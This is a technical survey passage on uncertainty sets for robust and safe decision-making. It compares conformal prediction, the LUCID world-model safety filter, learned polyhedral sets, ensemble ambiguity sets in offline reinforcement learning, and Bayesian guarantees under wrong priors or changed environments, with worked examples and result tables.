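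The guarantee requires the held-out cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. Under exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, and it can't exceed the threshold if its rank is k or lower. The set therefore contains the new outcome with probability at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α.

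The coverage guarantee holds for any distribution and any model, although a bad model produces a wide set. The proof uses only ranks, so it needs no concentration inequality and no union bound over outcomes. If ties have probability zero, the coverage is exactly k/(n + 1), which exceeds 1 − α by less than 1/(n + 1). Conformal sets therefore miss about as often as the user allows, unlike the robust MDPs that never violated their guarantees in Petrik and Russell's tests.

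### What the set covers

A calibrated prediction set covers the next observation, whereas a confidence region covers the transition probabilities. Planning with the prediction set can therefore be either less or more conservative than planning with a confidence region. If an action works 99% of the time and destroys the machine otherwise, "it works" is a valid 95% prediction set. A planner that treats this set as the list of possible next states ignores a failure that has a 63% chance of happening within 100 steps. If an action leads to a good or a bad state with equal probability, a set that covers each state's next observation with 95% probability must contain both. An adversary restricted only to that set can choose the bad state every time, however much data the planner has, whereas a confidence region would shrink towards the true probabilities as data accumulated.

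The coverage is also an average over cases. If 90% of cases come from familiar states with 100% coverage and 10% from rare states with 50% coverage, the overall figure is still 95%. A policy that spends most of its time in the rare states gets much lower coverage.

The planner can turn calibration into an ambiguity set by letting the adversary choose any distribution over the outcomes in the prediction set. Alternatively, the score can measure distance from a predicted distribution, which makes the threshold the radius of a ball around that distribution.

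### A calibrated ball in a learned world model

Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, take the second route with a method called LUCID. A world model compresses camera images into a latent state z, a long list of numbers, and predicts a distribution f(z,a) for the next latent state after action a. When the next image arrives, an encoder produces its own distribution for that state. The score is the KL divergence of the encoder's distribution from the prediction, which training also minimises. The ambiguity set contains every distribution g with

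KL(g ‖ f(z,a)) ≤ ε,

where ε is the conformal threshold.

Successive steps of a trajectory depend on each other, so their scores aren't exchangeable. Seo and Bajcsy therefore treat each trajectory as one case and score it by its largest step score. If the trajectories are exchangeable, the ball contains the encoder's distribution at every step of a new trajectory with probability at least 1 − α.

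This makes the ball large. Suppose each image reveals which of several discrete outcomes occurred, and the model predicts their probabilities correctly. An outcome with probability q then scores log(1/q). An outcome with a probability of 5% occurs in over 99% of 100-step trajectories, so at a 99% level the radius will almost always be at least log 20, or 3.0. As noted earlier, a KL ball of that size lets the adversary force any outcome with a probability of 5% or more. More data would not shrink the ball, because the ball has to cover the randomness of the environment as well as the model's errors.

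A large ball can also include latent states that correspond to no real scene, so a second constraint limits how much probability the adversary can put on states that an out-of-distribution detector flags as unfamiliar. Conformal calibration ensures that the detector accepts familiar states at the required rate, but nothing guarantees that it rejects impossible ones.

The planner solves a robust Bellman equation for safety,

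V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of min over g of E[V(z′)] },

where ℓ(z) is positive unless z is a failure. A safety filter lets the robot's ordinary policy act while the worst-case value of its action is positive, and overrides it otherwise. Neural networks approximate both players, and the two constraints enter as penalties, so the adversary can sometimes break them.

The first test uses a simulated car that must avoid a disc. The exact worst case is known at 125,000 grid points, so overcaution can be measured directly. Seo and Bajcsy trained the world model on 4,000 trajectories and calibrated it on 1,000 others at α = 0.01. The table shows the results when disturbances push the car off course.

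| Method | Safe states called unsafe | Unsafe states called safe | Failures with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 0.0% | 33.7% | 21.8% |
| Worst of ten sampled predictions | 16.2% | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| CVaR, worst 5% of predictions | 2.8% | 8.7% | 8.4% |
| LUCID | 2.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| LUCID, half the radius | 0.1% | 27.1% | – |
| LUCID, twice the radius | 73.3% | 0.7% | – |
| LUCID without the detector | 75.9% | 0.0% | – |

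The calibrated radius works much better than half or double that radius. But without the detector, the calibrated ball is as overcautious as the doubled one. Much of LUCID's precision therefore comes from the detector, which is not guaranteed to reject implausible states. When the disturbance instead reverses the steering at random, only two outcomes are possible, and taking the worst of ten samples classifies states about as accurately as LUCID.

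The main results report these errors and failures but not the set's coverage, which varies with the calibration data drawn. For independent trajectories and continuous scores, the theory shows that coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. With n = 1,000 trajectories and α = 0.01, coverage is at least 98.4% for 95% of calibration datasets.

In a harder simulation, a robot arm must slide one block onto another without knowing the block's mass, friction or bounciness. The table gives success and failure rates over 2,000 runs for two task policies (runs that time out count as neither).

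| Filter | Policy trained on rewards | Policy trained by imitation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% / 54% | 55% / 42% |
| Average prediction | 45% / 54% | 56% / 40% |
| Worst sampled prediction | 46% / 50% | 46% / 48% |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 39% / 48% | 13% / 19% |
| LUCID without the detector | 0% / 43% | 0% / 11% |
| LUCID | 73% / 19% | 63% / 24% |

With the imitation policy, two filters had fewer failures than LUCID, but one succeeded in 13% of runs and the other in none. Seo and Bajcsy also fixed the physical parameters, leaving only model error and the limited camera view as sources of uncertainty. LUCID then raised the first policy's success rate from 43% to 81%, compared with 60% for the average prediction, so the method also helps when the environment is not random.

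When a real robot served a fried egg, the filter reduced failures from 44% to 13%. It was calibrated on 50 trajectories, which can't support a coverage level above 50/51, or 98%. Even at that level, coverage is only guaranteed to reach about 94% in 95% of calibration datasets.

### Learning the shape and recalibrating

The score can also reflect the decision, as the weighted balls did in tabular problems. Chen, Zhou and Zhu (2026), in *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization*, do this for single decisions with a known loss function. Their score is

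s(x,y) = max over j of [ wⱼᵀ(y − f(x)) + bⱼ ],

so the set of outcomes below the threshold is a polyhedron with one face for each j. The algorithm has two steps:

1. On a learning dataset, choose the faces that give the lowest average worst-case loss, recomputing the conformal radius for each candidate shape.
2. Fix the shape and compute the final radius on fresh data.

The second step is necessary because the search favours shapes that happen to fit the learning cases closely, so a radius computed from them tends to be too small for new cases. Calibrating on fresh data restores the guarantee because the score then doesn't depend on the calibration data.

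In the main synthetic test, a decision-maker divides a unit budget between two actions with uncertain costs. The test uses 1,200 cases for the predictor, 300 for the set's shape, 300 for its radius and 1,000 for evaluation. The target coverage is 90%, and the figures are averages over 20 runs. Worst-case cost is the upper limit on cost that each method guarantees when its set contains the outcome, and regret measures the quality of the decision.

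| Set | Coverage | Area | Worst-case cost | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal box | 90.2% | 1.13 | 0.148 | 0.015 |
| Box with a separate limit for each cost | 91.4% | 0.86 | 0.100 | 0.027 |
| Conformal ball | 90.2% | 1.05 | 0.178 | 0.034 |
| Balls around samples from a generative model | 89.6% | 0.60 | 0.074 | 0.044 |
| Convex set from a neural network | 89.8% | 0.88 | 0.146 | 0.034 |
| Smallest polyhedron | 90.2% | 0.59 | 0.129 | 0.049 |
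| Learned polyhedron, no fresh data | 90.5% | 0.76 | 0.064 | 0.034 |
| Learned polyhedron, recalibrated | 89.8% | 0.72 | 0.054 | 0.032 |

The learned polyhedron gives the lowest worst-case cost, but decisions made with the plain box have less than half the regret. In terms of the earlier split of the gap, the learned shape reduces pessimism about the chosen decision but makes the decision itself slightly worse. The polyhedron with the smallest area has the highest regret in the table.

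The learned polyhedron's lead over the generative-model sets is uncertain because results varied widely between runs. On an inventory task, the generative-model sets had the lowest worst-case cost. In a test on buildings' heating and cooling loads, averaged over 80 random splits, the learned polyhedron again performed best among the methods with a guarantee.

Skipping recalibration did no visible harm in the main test, but coverage fell below the target in another test, where the outcome had four dimensions. The computation is also demanding. An exact solver proved its solution optimal within 30 minutes in only three of the 20 main runs, and the other 17 used gradient descent.

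A larger solver would not be enough to extend this method to an MDP, because the loss would be a value function that changes with the ambiguity set, and the distribution of outcomes would change with the policy.

### When prediction sets lose nothing

Reducing a full forecast to a set of outcomes discards information, and acting for the worst outcome in the set may look like a crude rule. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, prove that it costs nothing for an agent who cares about a quantile of utility. After seeing x, the agent takes an action a(x) and reports a guaranteed utility ν(x), subject to

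P[ u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X) ] ≥ 1 − α,

where u is the utility and Y the unknown outcome. The aim is to make the average guarantee as high as possible.

To see why prediction sets are enough, take any action rule and guarantee ν(x) that satisfy the condition. Let C(x) contain every outcome for which the chosen action earns at least ν(x). This set contains the true outcome with probability at least 1 − α, so it is a valid prediction set. The chosen action earns at least ν(x) in the worst case over C(x), so the max-min action, which has the best worst case, does too. For any valid method, there is therefore a prediction set for which the max-min rule guarantees at least as much. Conversely, the max-min rule on any valid prediction set gives a valid guarantee.

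The result requires a well-designed set. Kiyani and colleagues show that the best set need not consist of all outcomes below some score threshold, so a method that starts from a fixed score can miss it. Their algorithm works with any predictive model and keeps a distribution-free guarantee. In tests on medical diagnosis and recommendations, it achieved higher utility than existing conformal methods at every target level.

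The quantile in this theorem concerns the utility of one realised outcome, including ordinary luck. It differs from the percentile criterion, which concerns the expected return across uncertain models. When the probabilities are known exactly, no model uncertainty remains for the percentile criterion to cover. The agent here would still plan for bad luck, but could ignore any disaster with a probability below α.

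### Sets around several value estimates

Deep offline reinforcement learning often estimates action values directly, without a transition model. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. SAC-N trains N networks on the same logged data and uses the lowest of their estimates for each action. Their estimates tend to differ most where data are scarce, so the lowest estimate is more conservative there.

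Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as one member of a family. In each state, the N networks give N vectors of action values. The planner builds a set U(s) around these vectors and values the policy π in that state at

min over q in U(s) of Σ π(a|s) q(a),

plus a bonus for random behaviour. The adversary now chooses action values instead of transition probabilities. Three shapes are possible:

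- The box lets each action's value range from the lowest to the highest estimate, independently of the other actions. This reproduces SAC-N.
- The convex hull contains only the N vectors and their weighted averages, so the adversary has to use the same network, or the same mixture, for all actions.
- The ellipsoid uses the mean μ and covariance Σ of the estimates. Its worst case is μᵀπ − κ√(πᵀΣπ), with κ chosen to cover a given share of the vectors.

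The hull always lies inside the box, so it is never more cautious. Suppose one network predicts values of 10 and 0 for two actions, and another predicts 0 and 10. A policy that chooses each action with equal probability has a worst-case value of 0 over the box and 5 over the hull, because the box includes the case where both actions are worth 0, which neither network predicts. An ellipsoid that covers all the vectors contains the hull and is at least as cautious. An ellipsoid that covers 90% of the vectors can leave out extreme estimates, but it isn't always less cautious than the other shapes.

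The table shows how many standard deviations each set subtracts on average for ten networks and four actions with independent, normal errors. The ellipsoid row uses the radius that covers 90% of a normal distribution.

| Set | Policy that always takes one action | Policy that takes all four equally often |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| Convex hull | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 90% ellipsoid | 2.79 | 1.39 |

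The hull is the least cautious here because errors in different actions partly cancel. The ellipsoid is more cautious than one fixed policy requires because it covers all four action values together, while a 90% bound for that policy needs only 1.28 standard deviations. A credible region for a whole transition vector has the same weakness.

Chenreddy and Delage tested the shapes on logs from policies with different attitudes to risk, so the poorly recorded actions differ between logs. Scores are normalised so that a reference policy gets 100, and each score is an average over three logging policies.

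| Problem | Transitions | Box (SAC-N) | Hull | 90% ellipsoid | Logging policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine replacement | 10 per state | 84 | 86 | 90 | 93 |
| Machine replacement | 100 per state | 97 | 96 | 95 | 93 |
| RiverSwim | 10 per state | 47 | 58 | 60 | 5 |
| RiverSwim | 100 per state | 96 | 97 | 98 | 5 |
| CartPole | 1,000 | 76 | 74 | 79 | 90 |
| CartPole | 10,000 | 96 | 98 | 100 | 90 |
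| LunarLander | 1,000 | 69 | 74 | 97 | 89 |
| LunarLander | 10,000 | 93 | 99 | 101 | 89 |

The ellipsoid helps most when data are scarce, and the differences are small on the larger logs. The paper claims gains of up to 75% over the box on the small tabular datasets, but the largest gain in these averages is 28%, on RiverSwim. On the smallest logs for machine replacement and CartPole, all the methods did worse than the policy that collected the data, despite their pessimism.

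An ellipsoid covering 90% of the estimates generally did slightly better than one covering all of them on the small tabular logs. Chenreddy and Delage think this is because the 90% ellipsoid leaves out outlying networks. They also found that policies trained with the box became deterministic earlier and often settled on worse behaviour. This fits the table of standard deviations, where spreading risk across actions has no benefit under the box.

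One variant replaces the ensemble with an epinet, a single network that uses an extra random input to produce a distribution of estimates. It gives the ellipsoid in closed form and performed about as well as the ensemble with much less computation. It ranked among the top three methods on each of five Atari games.

None of these shapes comes with a coverage guarantee. The "90%" refers to the share of estimates inside the ellipsoid, and all the estimates can be wrong in the same direction. Their spread also depends on how the networks are trained. Chenreddy and Delage point out that, without regularisation, the training loss can reach its minimum when all the estimates are identical. The ellipsoid then shrinks to a point, even in states with almost no data. They leave finite-sample guarantees to future work.

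### When a new policy changes the data

Calibrating the spread of an ensemble would partly solve this. A planner could divide the error in each held-out trajectory's predicted return by the ensemble's spread, then set the radius using a conformal quantile of these scaled errors. The result would cover the next trajectory from the policy that collected the log. But planning requires a guarantee for a different policy, whose trajectories are not exchangeable with the held-out ones.

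Conformal coverage is an average over a distribution of cases, and changing the policy changes that distribution. If the logging policy takes a certain action in only 1% of cases, a 95% prediction set can miss every outcome of that action and still meet its target. The set would then have no coverage under a new policy that always takes the action. A confidence region avoids this problem because its bounds hold for every policy at once.

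A small change in policy can remove the coverage guarantee of a set calibrated on held-out trajectories. If the miss rate is at most α under the old policy, and no trajectory is more than c times as likely under the new one, the new miss rate is at most cα. A policy that makes some actions 5% more likely at each step can make a 100-step trajectory 1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ 131 times as likely. At α = 0.01, the bound then exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. A planner who knows both policies can correct for the change by reweighting the held-out trajectories, but with ratios this large, a few trajectories can dominate the weighted estimate.

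LUCID has a similar problem. Its filter overrides the policy's actions, and its adversary steers the world model towards unusual states, so both can shift the data away from the calibration distribution. Seo and Bajcsy acknowledge that this shift may weaken the coverage guarantee, and suggest calibration that adapts to the input. Calibrating on fresh trajectories from the new policy would restore exchangeability, but collecting them means running the policy before it has a guarantee.

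## Whether a tighter guarantee is still a safety guarantee

Most of the smaller ambiguity sets depend on a posterior, so their guarantees depend on the prior and on the model of how the data arise. One argument for keeping the larger sets is that these guarantees may fail if either is wrong. Another is that the larger sets also protect against errors outside the statistical analysis, such as a change in the environment after data collection ends.

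### A prior that makes breakdowns too rare

The machine from the earlier example earns 1 per step until it breaks down, with γ = 0.99. Suppose the true breakdown probability is 2% per step, which makes the true return 33.6. The planner's prior for this probability is a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 199, which has a mean of 0.5%. It gives a 1.8% chance that the probability is 2% or higher, so the true value is unlikely under the prior but still possible.

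After n recorded steps with k breakdowns, the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 199 + n − k. Its 95% quantile equals the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit for a log of n + 199 steps with k breakdowns. The prior therefore has the same effect as adding 199 breakdown-free steps to the log.

With 50 recorded steps, there is a 36% chance of seeing no breakdowns. The Bayesian upper limit is then 1.2%, which gives a guaranteed return of 45.8, far above the true return of 33.6. The Clopper–Pearson limit is 5.8%, which gives a guaranteed return of 14.8. There is a 37% chance of seeing exactly one breakdown, and the Bayesian guarantee is then 34.8, still slightly too high. With two or more breakdowns, the Bayesian guarantee does not exceed the true return. The nominal 95% Bayesian guarantee therefore fails on 74% of logs, while the Clopper–Pearson guarantee never fails here.

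If the prior were right and the breakdown probability were 0.5%, the true return would be 66.9, so a guarantee of 45.8 would be safe and much more useful than one of 14.8.

All the Bayesian methods share this failure. Because there are only two outcomes and one uncertain state, a credible L1 ball, RSVF and the VaR update produce the same limit in the logs where the guarantee fails.

A uniform prior can also be too optimistic about a particular transition. With two possible next states, it adds one sample in which the harmful state did not occur, but with 50 it adds 49. In the 50-state case, if the harmful state's true probability is 5%, the posterior's 95% upper limit is too low in 36% of logs with 20 samples. A credible L1 ball is wide enough despite this error because it has to cover the whole probability vector, but a bound fitted to a value function that depends only on the harmful state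 is too narrow.

### When the data outweigh the prior

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem explains why the prior usually stops mattering. Under regularity conditions, the posterior for a fixed number of parameters θ approaches a normal distribution,

θ ≈ N( θ̂, I(θ⋆)⁻¹/n ),

where θ̂ is the maximum likelihood estimate and I(θ⋆) is the Fisher information, which measures how much one observation reveals about θ. The estimate θ̂ has the same variance over repeated datasets, so credible intervals and confidence intervals come to agree. A prior worth a fixed number of observations moves the centre by an amount that shrinks like 1/n, whereas the interval's width shrinks only like 1/√n.

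The table shows how slowly this happens for the machine. Both methods aim for a violation rate of at most 5%.

| Recorded steps | Expected breakdowns | Bayesian violation rate | Clopper–Pearson violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 74% | 0% |
| 200 | 4 | 43% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 15% | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 8% | 4.5% |

At the true rate, 199 steps would contain about four breakdowns, but the prior treats them as containing none. The number of recorded breakdowns typically varies by about four in a log of 1,000 steps and by 14 in a log of 10,000. The missing four become negligible only when this variation is much larger than four. Correcting the prior therefore depends on how many breakdowns are recorded, and an equally wrong prior about an event ten times rarer takes ten times as many steps to correct.

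Rarely visited states cause the same problem. If a state-action pair accounts for 0.1% of the log, a million transitions include only 1,000 from that pair. If the logging policy never took the action, the data never update a separate prior for that pair. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* excludes these cases from its large-sample results by assuming that the log eventually contains every pair infinitely often and that the prior becomes negligible. No amount of data can correct a prior that gives the truth zero probability, for instance by treating a possible transition as impossible.

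The agreement also takes more data to reach at high confidence levels. In the problem with 50 states and five actions, a credible region allows each state-action pair a failure probability of only 0.02%. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the normal approximation to a tail probability hardly matters when the allowed probability is 5%, but it is five times as large as an allowed probability of 0.02%.

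### A model family that excludes the truth

More data can outweigh a wrong prior, but it cannot correct a model family that excludes the true distribution. In *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Shapiro, Zhou and Lin (2023) prove that the posterior then concentrates on the members of the family from which the true distribution has the smallest KL divergence. The credible region therefore keeps shrinking, but around the wrong distributions. The proof assumes, among other things, a compact parameter set and a prior density that stays above some positive constant.

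Suppose the planner assumes that a machine is equally likely to break down in either of two operating states, but the true probabilities are 1% in the first and 5% in the second. If 90% of the logged data come from the first state, the posterior converges to the weighted average, 1.4%. A policy that keeps the machine in the second state has a true return of 16.8, but its guaranteed return rises towards 41.9 as the data accumulate. With enough data, the guaranteed return almost always exceeds the true return.

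Dropping the prior doesn't solve this, because a Clopper–Pearson interval for the pooled counts also converges to 1.4%. It relies on the same assumption that the two states are alike. "Distribution-free" describes what a method assumes about the probabilities, and such a method can still pool observations that come from different distributions.

### What the published tests can show

In Petrik and Russell's one-step tests, the true model was drawn from the same prior that the Bayesian methods used. A bound at the 5% quantile must then fail in 5% of cases on average, so RSVF's violation rate of about 5% confirms only that the algorithm computes the quantile correctly. That rate doesn't show how the bound performs when the prior is wrong.

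In the machine example, such a test can hide how often the limit fails when the machine is most dangerous. If an experimenter drew each breakdown probability from the prior and simulated 50 steps, the Bayesian limit would fail in exactly 5% of trials. But the limit is never lower than 1.2%, so it never fails for the 91% of draws with breakdown probabilities below that value. All the failures occur in the 9% of draws with the highest breakdown probabilities, where the limit fails more than half the time.

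Among the full MDPs in the same paper, the population model's prior used the correct growth equation, but RiverSwim combined a fixed true model with a uniform prior that gave some probability to unreachable next states. No violations occurred in RiverSwim, which is some evidence that the methods tolerate a poor prior. But the test covered only one true model, and dividing δ among the state-action pairs had already made every guarantee very cautious.

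The test models in *Percentile Criterion Optimization* come from the same posterior as the training models, so an error in the posterior affects both equally. Results on the training and test models follow similar trends, which suggests only that the policies don't overfit the sampled models.

A direct test would fix the true model at several unfavourable values, give the planner a prior that makes those values unlikely, generate many logs and count how often the guarantee fails. Two papers on single decisions come close, because they fix the true model and use a wrong model family. But both measure the cost of the resulting decisions, not how often a cost estimate was too low.

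Shapiro and colleagues use the newsvendor problem, in which a seller orders stock before knowing demand. Each unsold unit costs 3 and each unit of unmet demand costs 8. True demand follows a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 10, cut off below zero, but the model uses an exponential distribution.

This particular mistake is conservative because it makes the seller overestimate the cost. With unlimited data, the closest exponential distribution has a mean of 12.9 and predicts a cost of about 50 for its best order, whose true cost is about 31. If demand were instead exponential with mean 20 and the seller fitted a normal distribution, the predicted cost would be too low, at about 73 compared with a true cost of about 80. A test with one wrong family therefore can't show that a method is safe under misspecification in general.

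### Combining a posterior with a worst case

Bayesian distributionally robust optimisation, the method that Shapiro and colleagues propose, adds protection against a wrong family. For each parameter θ, an adversary may replace the model's distribution f_θ with any distribution Q within a KL divergence of ε. The planner then averages the worst cases over the posterior and chooses the decision x that solves

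min over x of E_θ[ max over Q with KL(Q ‖ f_θ) ≤ ε of E_Q[cost(x)] ].

For small ε, the inner maximum is about the mean cost plus √(2ε) standard deviations. Because the formula averages over θ, it does not guarantee that the true cost stays below the estimate with probability 1 − δ. For a given θ, the worst case is an upper bound on the true cost if the ball contains the true distribution, and the radius needed to contain it depends on that distribution.

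The table shows some of the newsvendor results for 20 observations and 200 repetitions. Each cell gives the average cost, then its variance. The larger radius is an estimate of how far the true distribution is from the model. The smaller radius is just large enough for the ball to contain some distribution under which the best order for the observed data is optimal.

| Method | Wrong family | Correct family |
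|---|---|---|
| Posterior average, no adversary | 32.2 / 833 | 80.2 / 10,774 |
| Adversary with the smaller radius | 33.2 / 601 | 80.2 / 8,969 |
| Adversary with the larger radius | 38.6 / 479 | 86.2 / 7,471 |
| Observed demand only, no model | 32.2 / 754 | 80.7 / 10,570 |

With the smaller radius, the method reduces the variance by 28% under the wrong family and raises the average cost by only 3%. That radius averages 0.03, but the true distribution diverges by about 0.15 from the closest exponential. The ball therefore usually excludes the true distribution, so the lower variance doesn't come with a guarantee. The method did better under the correct family, but worse under the wrong one, than a robust method built around the observed data with a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move.

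Shapiro and colleagues also outline a version that guards against a wrong prior, in which the adversary may replace the posterior itself with any distribution within a KL divergence of ε. For the machine that ran for 50 steps without a breakdown, the posterior from a uniform prior is at a divergence of 2.3 from the planner's posterior, so ε must be at least 2.3 to include it. That set also contains distributions with a 59% chance that the breakdown probability exceeds 2%, compared with 0.7% in the planner's posterior. A set this large protects against a wrong prior, but it removes much of the benefit of an informative one.

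Dellaporta and colleagues use a single worst case in place of an average of worst cases. They propose two ambiguity sets of outcome distributions Q:

KL(Q ‖ posterior predictive) ≤ ε and E_θ[ KL(Q ‖ f_θ) ] ≤ ε.

The posterior predictive is the average of the f_θ over the posterior. For either set, the worst-case cost is an upper bound on the true cost if the set contains the true distribution. The second set contains it only if the radius is at least the posterior average of KL(true distribution ‖ f_θ). The first set never needs a larger radius than the second to contain it.

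An earlier version of the work, Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimisation with Bayesian Ambiguity Sets*, gives the required radius for a normal model with known variance σ²:

ε⋆ = ( (μ⋆ − μₙ)² + σₙ² ) / (2σ²).

Here μ⋆ is the true mean, and μₙ and σₙ are the posterior mean and standard deviation. Suppose σ is 10, the true mean is 25, and 20 observations also average 25. A prior with mean 15 and standard deviation 2 pulls the posterior mean down to 19.4, and the required radius is 0.165. If the prior had the same standard deviation but were centred on 25, the required radius would be 0.011.

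The planner can't detect this from the posterior alone. If the posterior were correct, the required radius would average 0.022 and stay below 0.054 with 95% probability. A planner who relied on those figures would choose a radius at most a third of the one actually needed. Dellaporta and colleagues suggest estimating the radius from the data, but the estimate may be too small, in which case the upper bound may not hold.

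Their newsvendor tests include one case where the model family is wrong, because it uses a normal distribution for demand that can't be negative. With few samples from the model, the second set gave a better trade-off between average cost and variance than the method of Shapiro and colleagues. With 900 samples, the methods performed similarly. Another test uses real weekly returns of 28 stocks, which weren't drawn from a prior. The second set and Shapiro and colleagues' method again had similar trade-offs, but solving the problem took 0.01 seconds with the second set, compared with 4.5 seconds for the older method.

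### Slack as protection against a wrong prior

Some of the slack in larger sets protects against a wrong prior. In the earlier one-step example with five next states, the credible region's bound was about 3.7 posterior standard deviations below the mean, although a 95% guarantee for that value function needs only 1.64. If sampling error and the posterior have about the same spread, the prior can raise the posterior mean by two standard deviations before the violation rate reaches 5%. A bound at the posterior quantile has no such margin, so raising the mean by one standard deviation increases its violation rate from 5% to 26%.

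A planner who moves to a tighter Bayesian set should therefore examine the prior more carefully. But the amount of protection depends on the number of next states, which is unrelated to how wrong the prior is. The machine has two possible next states, and its credible region has no spare margin.

### Slack as protection against a changed environment

Slack can also cover a change in the environment, but more data shrinks the slack without shrinking the change. For example, an action in the problem with 50 states and five actions might lead to states worth 1 with 50% probability and to states worth 0 otherwise. After the log ends, the probability of reaching a state worth 1 falls to 45%.

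The table compares three lower bounds on the expected next value at δ = 0.05, each with a normal approximation. The first comes from the L1 concentration set, and the second is a posterior quantile with failure probability δ/S. The third subtracts a fixed 0.05 from that quantile to allow for a change of this size. Each cell shows how far the bound lies below the estimate, then how often the bound exceeds the new true value of 0.45.

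| Samples per pair | L1 concentration set | Posterior quantile | Quantile with a margin of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.46 / 0% | 0.15 / 1.8% | 0.20 / 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.15 / 0% | 0.05 / 53% | 0.10 / 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 / 76% | 0.02 / 100% | 0.07 / 0.1% |

The objection to tight sets holds with 1,000 samples, where the L1 set still covers the change and the quantile fails in about half of logs. But with 10,000 samples the L1 set also fails in most logs, even though the estimate of the old environment is more accurate. The bound with a deliberate margin works at every sample size, and with 100 or 1,000 samples it is also much tighter than the L1 set.

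Accidental slack also varies across states. A state with 10,000 recorded transitions has a radius one-tenth as large as a state with 100, but its dynamics are no less likely to change. The set therefore offers the least protection when the change affects the most frequently visited states, which is also when the policy most needs protection.

Rectangular sets allow for the worst case in every state at once, which is useful when one cause affects all the states, such as wear on the whole machine. For a policy that visits 50 states equally often, the VaR update allows for 3.1 standard errors per state, although sampling error alone requires only 0.23. If next values vary as much as in the table, the extra allowance covers a drop of 0.14 in every state's expected next value with 100 samples per pair, but only 0.014 with 10,000. A designer can keep the rectangular structure and add a fixed margin,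 so this protection doesn't require an oversized radius either.

### Hidden variables

An unrecorded variable can make the log misleading even if the environment doesn't change. Suppose doctors gave a treatment mostly to healthier patients and the log doesn't record their health. If 80% of the treated patients recovered but only 60% would recover if everyone received the treatment, the observed frequency converges to 80% instead of 60%. An L1 set with the table's radius covers this gap of 0.2 only up to about 540 samples, after which its guarantee tends to fail.

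The safety theorems don't cover this case, because they assume that each recorded next state is a draw from the true transition probabilities. To choose the size of an uncertainty set here, the planner has to assume a limit on how much healthier the treated patients could have been. The planner can't get that limit from the log, but might get it from medical knowledge or a small randomised trial.

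### A set sized for contamination

Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, build a set for a stated amount of change. They assume that outcomes in deployment follow

(1 − ε) × (original distribution) + ε × (any distribution),

so that a share ε comes from an arbitrary source. This is Huber's contamination model, and the resulting collection of distributions is a credal set, a convex and closed set of plausible distributions. The worst-case cost has a simple form,

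(1 − ε) × (average cost) + ε × (highest cost).

In an MDP with finitely many states, the planner could apply the same idea to the next value by using (1 − ε) times a lower bound on p⋆ᵀv plus ε times the lowest entry of v. The table's change from 50% to 45% is exactly the worst case for ε = 10%. An L1 ball of radius 2ε around the original distribution also contains the credal set, but it is more conservative for this kind of contamination because it lets the adversary take all of the moved probability from the good states, which would lower their chance to 40%.

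The highest cost can be infinite if outcomes are unbounded, as with heavy-tailed demand. Chen and colleagues therefore confine the adversary to a bounded "bulk" region that contains most of the original distribution, and control the cost outside it with a separate assumption about the tails. They fit the region's shape on one part of the data and its size on another, so that

P[ the region contains at least 1 − γ of the original distribution ] ≥ 1 − δ.

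The proof uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, so γ can't be smaller than √(log(2/δ)/(2m)) with m observations in the second part. At δ = 0.05, this minimum is 4.3% for 1,000 observations and 13.6% for 100. The certificate doesn't require a prior, and the centre of the set can come from a Bayesian model, a fitted model or the observed data.

Their experiments include changes that the training data do not reflect, such as differences in house prices between parts of California and in online comments about different demographic groups. They report better results on the new data and shorter solving times than standard robust methods.

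Choosing the tolerance ε still requires judgement, and Chen and colleagues suggest using validation to choose it when no deployment data exist. A planner who relies on accidental slack makes the same judgement without realizing it.
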